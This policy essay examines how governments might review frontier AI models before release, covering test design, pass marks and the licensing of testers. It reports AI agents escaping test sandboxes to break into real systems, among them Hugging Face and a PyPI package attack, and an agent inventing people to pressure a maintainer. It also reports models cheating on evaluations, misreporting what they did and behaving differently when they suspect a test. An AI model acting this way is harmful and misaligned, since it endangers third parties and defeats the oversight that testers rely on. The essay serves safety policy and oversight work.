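A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Nolan relayed an account by two OpenAI researchers, given at a security conference, of how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face. The agents were evaluating an unreleased model in early May and struggling with their security tasks, so they began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. A review just before launch would have been too late to prevent this.

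Companies also use unreleased models to build better ones. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly automate AI research this way, with little outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that competition may lead companies to release less and keep their best systems for themselves. The 30 days in the June order are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company would never have to enter the review.

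The August framework may briefly restrict internal use. Axios reported limits on employees' access, which Nolan took to mean that a developer's own staff couldn't freely use their model during the 30-day review. But companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so staff could have been using one for months beforehand. The limits can't be total either, since engineers may need access to fix problems the testers find.

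Thomas goes further and would require even models meant only for internal use to pass safety tests. Medicine has a precedent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug companies must send trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale. Lawmakers may not always need new wording to regulate AI models before public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that "deploy" could cover more than public release in most of the legal texts it examined.

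It is hard to define when internal deployment begins. Developers have to run a model to test it, so they can't have test results before they first run it. A rule could apply when the model moves from testing to real work, such as writing the company's code. That would cover a model that is speeding up research, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began during testing. Rules on how developers isolate models during testing would be more useful in such cases.

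Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose an internal model's capabilities, how staff use it, what safety measures apply and who is responsible for it. This would be a lighter requirement than approval. Some of this information could go into the private reports that laws in California and New York already require. Officials could then ask to test a worrying model early. Requiring approval for internal use would give officials more control, but it could delay research as well as products, and companies would oppose it much more strongly.

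### When an updated model counts as new

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model. The company attributed all the improvement to further reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A review that treated only newly pretrained models as new would have missed this increase.

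Treating every change as a new model would be just as bad. Developers often run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, and they couldn't do this if each version needed a 30-day review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and Campus Technology relayed a Politico report that the White House agreed. That is sensible for small adjustments, but nobody outside the review knows whether the framework defines which adjustments count as small.

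Officials could instead require a short, fixed set of tests after each substantial round of training, and a full review only if the score rises by a set amount. They should compare the score with that of the last version they reviewed. Suppose a rise of ten points triggers a review and each update adds four points. The third update would then trigger a review because the total rise is twelve points, whereas comparing each version only with the one before it would never trigger one. The short tests would also have to cover safeguards, since an update can make a model easier to misuse without making it more capable.

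This works when the developer makes the changes. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, and no government could test every version. Before the developer publishes the weights, testers would have to try to make the most dangerous version that someone could cheaply make from the model, and judge the model by that version.

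## What a test measures, and what result should hold back a model

A pre-release test is meant to help decide whether to release a model, but the result only shows what the model did in an artificial setting with a certain amount of time and money. Whoever decides also has to judge whether the safeguards will hold, how far to trust the score, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### From access to a score

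Testers first need access to the model, usually through the kind of programming interface customers use. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) combined this access with a questionnaire and an interview. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

A developer can also refuse access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

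Testers choose which dangers to look for and write tasks for each. They run the tasks once with the model's safeguards off and once with them on. If the model completes a harmful task only with the safeguards off, it has a dangerous capability, but its safeguards block it.

Scoring is fairly simple in hacking tests. UK AISI hides a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, inside a simulated system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag by permitted means. In larger simulations, testers also count how many steps of an attack the model completes. In April, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones", its 32-step network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and had completed 22 steps on average. The choice of score matters here, because the model finished 30% of its attempts but completed 69% of the steps on average. An attacker who can keep trying cares mostly about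 the best attempt, and in this test the best attempts completed all 32 steps.

### Hacking alone, or biology and deception too

The benchmark in the June 2026 order covers only hacking. Under Hassabis's wider proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States.

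Hacking is the easiest of these dangers to test, because testers can build a network, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. Nobody can safely test biological weapons that way, so testers have to use substitutes, such as asking the model about laboratory problems or comparing how far inexperienced people get with and without its help. A high score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but experts can still disagree about how much closer that knowledge brings someone to a weapon.

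Deception is even harder to test for, since a model might deceive people only when nobody seems to be checking. Testers can give the model a task with a tempting shortcut, then compare what it did with what it reported doing.

The order's narrow scope is defensible, because the NSA knows a great deal about hacking and officials have only 30 days. But not testing for deception weakens even the hacking test, because officials can't tell whether a model with a low score lacks the skill or is hiding it.

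### UK AISI's hardest simulated network

Zero Energy is the most demanding network test that UK AISI has published. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it.

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", which had a weak route planted for models to find, Zero Energy required a model to find a way in that the designers hadn't intended.

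The models worked without human help. These were the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The figures in most headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

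Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders and responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended. They had no login details but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it separately.

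The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the task harder or easier, because the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through. UK AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

### What the Zero Energy result means for a release

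GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on this network in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence of ability. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks the ability is weaker, because UK AISI thinks that model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The result is much weaker evidence of what customers could do with the released model, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had and vets people who want fuller access for security work. An official deciding whether to allow a release would also need results with those safeguards on.

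OpenAI has published one such result for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the company's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may notice a user who keeps trying. But a high refusal rate doesn't protect anyone for long unless the company also monitors accounts.

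A different hacking test showed a smaller improvement between the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, in four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any at the top level, "Elite". An official who saw only the Zero Energy results would conclude that OpenAI's models had gone from complete failure to complete success, whereas Irregular's results on hard challenges suggest that their ability slightly more than doubled. Both tests may be sound, but a pass mark set for one can't simply be applied to the other.

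### Why a score can be too low or too high

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. Testers can raise the score by giving the model better instructions, better tools or a larger budget, which they call elicitation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that one set of UK AISI estimates assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which a well-funded attacker could easily exceed.

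Testing an unfinished model can have the same effect. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Luck could explain some of the difference on "The Last Ones", since ten attempts is a small sample.

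Some tests are too easy to measure the strongest models accurately. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a regulator had set the limit at 24 hours, METR could not have said confidently whether the model was above it.

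Cheating can make a score too high. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as looking up a published solution instead of working one out. Every model UK AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

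UK AISI reads transcripts by hand, with help from another AI model, so that successful cheating doesn't inflate its published results. This takes time and doesn't always make a test's results usable. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials also shouldn't dismiss cheating just because it doesn't count towards the score, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may also break a customer's rules.

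Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model did not necessarily change its behaviour in all of those runs.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often such suspicions make a difference, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how those choices changed. If a model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audits make it look safer than it is. Reading the model's reasoning can't settle this,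 because Anthropic found with the earlier Mythos 5 that this awareness doesn't always appear in the text.

Suspicion weakens a result like Zero Energy's much less. A model can hide a skill, but if testers have ruled out cheating, a model that breaks into a network must have the skill to do so. Officials can therefore trust a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that finds nothing.

### False alarms and missed dangers

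Even a good test makes mistakes, and their effect depends on how many models are dangerous in the first place. Suppose that officials test 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the test is right 90% of the time for both kinds:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe models | 9 | 81 | 90 |

If 10 of 100 models are dangerous and a test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models, it will flag 18 models on average, and half of those will be safe. If only 2 of the 100 were dangerous, the test would flag about 12 on average, and roughly 10 of those would be safe.

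Officials could test the 18 flagged models again. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, the false alarms would fall from nine to about one. But it would also clear about one more dangerous model by mistake, raising the number missed from one to about two. In practice, the second test would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes. For example, a model that hides its ability in one test may hide it in the next.

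The right decision also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that holding back a model costs $100 million, and that releasing a dangerous one causes $5 billion of damage that holding it back would have prevented. Officials should then hold back any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous (100 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.02). That means holding back a flagged model, which has a 50% chance, and allowing the release of a cleared one, which has a 1 in 82 chance, or about 1.2%. If the damage were $10 billion, the limit would fall to 1%, and officials should hold back even a cleared model. However good the test is, someone has to put a value on the harm to set the pass mark.

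Tests of safeguards also need large samples. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get around a model's safeguards and all of them are blocked. The safeguards could still fail about 1% of the time, because safeguards with that failure rate have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of blocking all 300 attempts. At that rate, if people made a million such attempts after the release, about 10,000 would succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%, testers would need around 30,000 attempts, all of them blocked.

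Making 30,000 short requests is quite cheap, but 30,000 runs as long as those on Zero Energy would cost about $5 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble those people will make later, but attackers look for weak points and may find a method that the testers never tried.

### The thresholds that developers publish

The US government has published no pass mark, and the nearest public equivalents are in the developers' own safety policies.

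OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. UK AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, mainly because of the second condition.

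Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework puts more emphasis on consequences. A model reaches its hacking threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy from the same year had no formal threshold for hacking. It had one for chemical and biological weapons, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them.

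The same model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's. A model that can break into a well-defended network might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but Google's definition also requires a judgement about how much worse attacks would become. All three companies define their thresholds in words, not as scores on a named test, and words such as "many" and "severe" leave a lot of room for disagreement. Each company also decides whether its own model has reached its thresholds.

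A company may release a model that exceeds any of these thresholds if it considers the safeguards strong enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A government pass mark could work the same way, with one standard for recognising a dangerous ability and another for the safeguards that a model with that ability needs.

### What should follow a bad result

A delay is useful only if someone uses it to reduce the danger. The developer might repair a safeguard, or the makers of other software might fix the flaws the model can find. If nobody is doing either, the model will be just as dangerous a month later, and a competitor may have released a similar one by then.

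Limiting access is a good response to a model that can hack, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, which was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer at first kept entirely from the public, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos*. OpenAI offers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra to a smaller group of approved security users. Limiting access is less useful for a model that can help make biological weapons, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for that help.

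Stronger safeguards let the public use a dangerous model, but they also interrupt harmless work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the rate of user interruptions from Fable 5's safeguards at about 5%. The developer can loosen the safeguards after release as it learns which interruptions were unnecessary, but it can't take back help already given to an attacker.

Refusing to allow a release makes sense when no safeguard would be good enough. The clearest case is an open-weight model with a very dangerous ability, since people can remove its safeguards after downloading it. A closed model that repeatedly deceives its testers might be another, because nobody could rely on its other test results.

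Officials could avoid many disputes by choosing among these responses before they see a model's results. For example, they might decide that a closed model able to break into a well-defended network can be released to the public if its safeguards withstand a set number of attacks. If the safeguards fail, only approved users could have the model until it passes a retest. The developer would then know what it had to fix. In June, by contrast, Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards mattered.

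### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is long enough to run an existing test. According to Constantin, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 by running several attempts at once. CAISI took 22 days to assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

The rest of the work is harder to fit in. Suppose testers need three days to set up a model, four days to run it and a week to check the transcripts for cheating. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted a 14-day review. These steps would take up all 14 days, leaving no time to test the safeguards. A 30-day review would leave 16 days to test the safeguards, make any repairs and retest. In June, 18 days passed between the Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 and its withdrawal, although Anthropic had to train only one new classifier.

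Nobody can build a difficult new test in 30 days. The Zero Energy test network took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. Testers can still use it to show that a model is dangerous, but they can no longer use it to distinguish between the strongest models, so they will need a harder network before the next generation arrives. A biology study that compares people working with and without a model may also take longer than a month.

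The testers have to be available too. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an accident that it reported in August. On October 1, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. A developer that had planned a 30-day review for September might have had to wait or launch its model without those tests.

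It would help to start testing earlier. Testers could work on an unfinished version for several months, settle their methods and look for safeguards that need repair, then spend the last 30 days checking the version that customers will get. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2, for example, date from September 23, about seven weeks before it published them. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development itself, which is another reason to test early. But developers would have to give up more secrecy, and the June order doesn't require early access.

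Nguyen and colleagues doubt that any single test before release can be relied on so heavily. They argue there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and would rather certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring than one version of a model on one date. This would make the 30 days somewhat less critical for closed models, but not for open-weight ones, which nobody can recall after release.

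## Who is qualified to test

In the summer of 2026, two leading outside testers, the security firm Irregular and UK AISI, learned that models had attacked real people and organisations during their tests. Both testers knew a great deal about hacking but had not properly controlled the models. No public US standard requires testers to control the models they test.

### What a tester needs

A tester has to understand the danger being tested for and know how to get a model to show its full ability. People who can build a realistic company network for a model to attack may know nothing about biological viruses, so a tester might be qualified for one kind of test but not another.

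Some tests also require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Only people with clearance can work with the NSA's hacking benchmark, and much of the information needed to write good questions about nuclear weapons is also classified.

The tester's computers have to protect a valuable unreleased model from theft. They also have to contain the model, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what it can reach.

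Besides sending the model questions, testers may need deep access, such as a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or even its weights and training data. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

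A tester should also have nothing to gain or lose from the result, and should be safe from lawsuits for doing the job properly. US law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and developers' terms of use often forbid getting around safeguards. A contract with the developer removes most of this legal risk, but it can't authorise a tester to break into another company's systems. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* says the summer's incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws.

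Meeting all these requirements at once is hard. The private firms with the most experience testing frontier models gained it by working for the developers. Irregular counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients, and in September 2025 it raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. Nobody has shown that working for developers affected its results. But few companies build frontier models, so a firm that lost one as a client would have trouble replacing it.

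A tester that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access. METR took no payment for evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to do the work.

Deep access also makes a tester's mistakes more serious, because someone could steal the model's weights or a version without safeguards could leak. Requiring security clearances shrinks the pool of testers, since US clearances generally go only to citizens and can take months. Staff who work on classified tests may also be unable to publish what they find.

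Cutting a model off from the internet can make a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. The firm has nevertheless cut off internet access entirely until it has a new way to contain models, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

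### The testing incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in July began in OpenAI's own test environment, with no outside tester involved. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test, and that the company took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

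The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they were online:

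- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
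- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Models from OpenAI and Meta had also broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had mistaken a real website for the fictional target with the same name. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made unauthorised changes to another company's systems, according to a report that Nolan relayed.

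Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight". It said it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It also said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Staff are unlikely to catch something that rare by reading a sample of transcripts. With six bad runs among 141,006, someone who read 1,000 at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. A tester therefore needs software that monitors every run and can stop it.

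Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

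The activity began on July 25, but UK AISI's general security monitoring didn't detect it until July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no system for monitoring the test itself, and they hadn't told the agents what internet use was allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

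Each failure suggests a condition for a tester's licence:

| Incident | What went wrong | Condition for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Models escaped through an unknown flaw, and staff took a week to find out | More than one layer of isolation, with live monitoring, for developers as well as outside testers |
| Irregular's tests | The internet was on by mistake, and a fictional target had a real name | A check of connections, names and addresses before every run |
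| UK AISI's tests | The internet was on deliberately, without clear limits or live monitoring | A written reason for any internet access, explicit limits, and a monitor that can stop the run |
| Anthropic's first search | It missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident | Complete records, and an outside investigation after any incident |

Anthropic originally considered its incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Testers can't rely on a model to respect the limits of an exercise, so the isolation has to hold even when the model tries to get past it.

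A licence should also require testers to report incidents properly. UK AISI named the models, counted their actions, gave the times and said it would seek an independent review, but Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Anthropic has since written something close to a draft licence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that it now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards:

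- Run the tests in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State what is in and out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
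- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

These practices would probably have prevented most of the summer's incidents. But Anthropic wrote them for the organisations that test its own models. A developer could use rules like these as a pretext for shutting out a critical tester, and outsiders would have trouble recognising the pretext. A developer couldn't do this so easily if an independent body issued the licence.

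### How the candidates compare

No organisation meets every requirement:

| Candidate | Strongest subjects | US clearances | Access to unreleased models | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Hacking | Yes | Through the voluntary review | High |
| CAISI | Broad, with help from other agencies | Yes, including through partner agencies | Agreements with five developers | High, but it is close to the White House |
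| National laboratories | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Through government agencies | Fairly high |
| UK AISI | Broad | No, it relies on British ones | By agreement with developers | High |
| METR and Apollo Research | Autonomy and deception | None announced | By agreement with developers | Moderate, since they need access |
| Irregular | Hacking | None announced | As a contractor | Low, since developers are its clients |
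| Assurance firms | Company controls and records | Varies | As a contractor | Moderate, since clients pay but professional rules apply |

The NSA is an obvious choice for classified hacking tests, but it already decides which models the review covers, and its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems. If a model found a flaw in widely used software, the agency might prefer to exploit it quietly instead of getting it fixed.

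CAISI has the best published record of any US government tester, with more than 40 evaluations by May, but its position has since weakened. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, called the unit "tiny" and noted that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

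Officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CAISI doesn't need developers' approval, but developers and the public may wonder whether its findings are free of political pressure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, but not necessarily harder to influence it.

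CAISI is small, so it relies on outside expertise. Since 2024 it has led the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together testers from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies. It also works with private companies. In October, Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry risks that it developed in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by a frontier developer is helping to build the government's tests. That may be acceptable if the test is public and others can check it, but it would be a bigger problem if the test were secret.

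The Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have classified computers and know far more about nuclear weapons than any private tester. But they have other work to do, and some also cooperate with developers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer.

UK AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, all from the British government, so it depends on developers for access but not for income. American officials might object to a foreign agency testing the most sensitive models. Its July incident counts against it, though it responded quickly and reported the incident in full.

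METR and Apollo Research are better known for studying how models behave when they work on their own or have a reason to deceive. An outside evaluator can give unwelcome advice, as Apollo did in 2025 when it recommended against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the recommendation when it released the finished model.

Such groups work under very different conditions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to study the Hugging Face break-in but limited them to one week of events. They read about 1,300 transcripts and produced a 91-page analysis. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate Anthropic's incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are better, but METR got them because Anthropic agreed. A licence could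 guarantee similar access every time.

Accounting and assurance firms, which check companies' records and controls, have the least experience with frontier models. Avani Desai, who runs one of these firms, Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how they might be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. An assurance firm could check whether a developer ran the tests it described, and METR or UK AISI could repeat some of them.

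### How other systems qualify testers

Many industries use ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. To be accredited, a laboratory has to show an accreditation body that its staff are competent, its equipment and methods work, and it can manage conflicts of interest. It must also estimate the uncertainty in its results where relevant. Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test drinking water can't use that accreditation for testing car brakes.

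Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which several labs examine the same sample and compare results. AI testers could do something similar with a model that has a known dangerous ability or a hidden goal, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. A tester that repeatedly missed the problem wouldn't get a licence for that kind of test.

NIST already runs a laboratory accreditation programme that includes computer security. A company that wants official approval for an encryption product chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to test it. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then review the results before approving the product. This step has sometimes taken more than a year, and a review of AI models would have to be much faster.

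Accreditation of this kind works best when the tests stay the same for years, but the most useful test for a frontier model may be only a few months old. Running a test consistently also doesn't make it a good test. An accreditor would therefore have to assess how testers design and replace their tests as well as how they run them. It would also need to visit more often than the usual every two years or so, since open internet access became too risky for UK AISI within a few generations of models.

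Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help them comply with the AI Act. Under the code, independent external evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, experience in testing models, and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer chooses the evaluator. A developer that searches early enough and finds nobody qualified can proceed without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

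These criteria are a reasonable start, but they mainly cover skill and confidentiality. Irregular might well have met them when its tests went wrong, so a licence based on them would also need conditions on keeping the model contained.

Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this requirement as a first for a state law. A yearly audit can reveal whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but the company may release several models between audits, so audits complement testing before release but can't replace it. The law gives auditors more than a year to prepare, while the White House has set a much tighter deadline.

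### The White House accord and its auditors

In the White House accord of September 29, six companies committed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other".

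The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company hire either one. An evaluator would test the model, but an auditor might only examine records and interview staff, so a favourable report wouldn't necessarily mean that an outsider had tested the model.

On December 3 the companies gave themselves until December 31 to hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the words of the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording leaves out evaluators, although monitoring a model's safety sounds more like an evaluator's job than an auditor's.

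The accord doesn't appear to set any particular standard for auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that it names no auditors. Desai says it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the auditors' work. Her firm sells such audits and could benefit from these rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

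Another professional auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Undercutting is a serious risk when customers can't easily judge quality. A company that wants only a certificate has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

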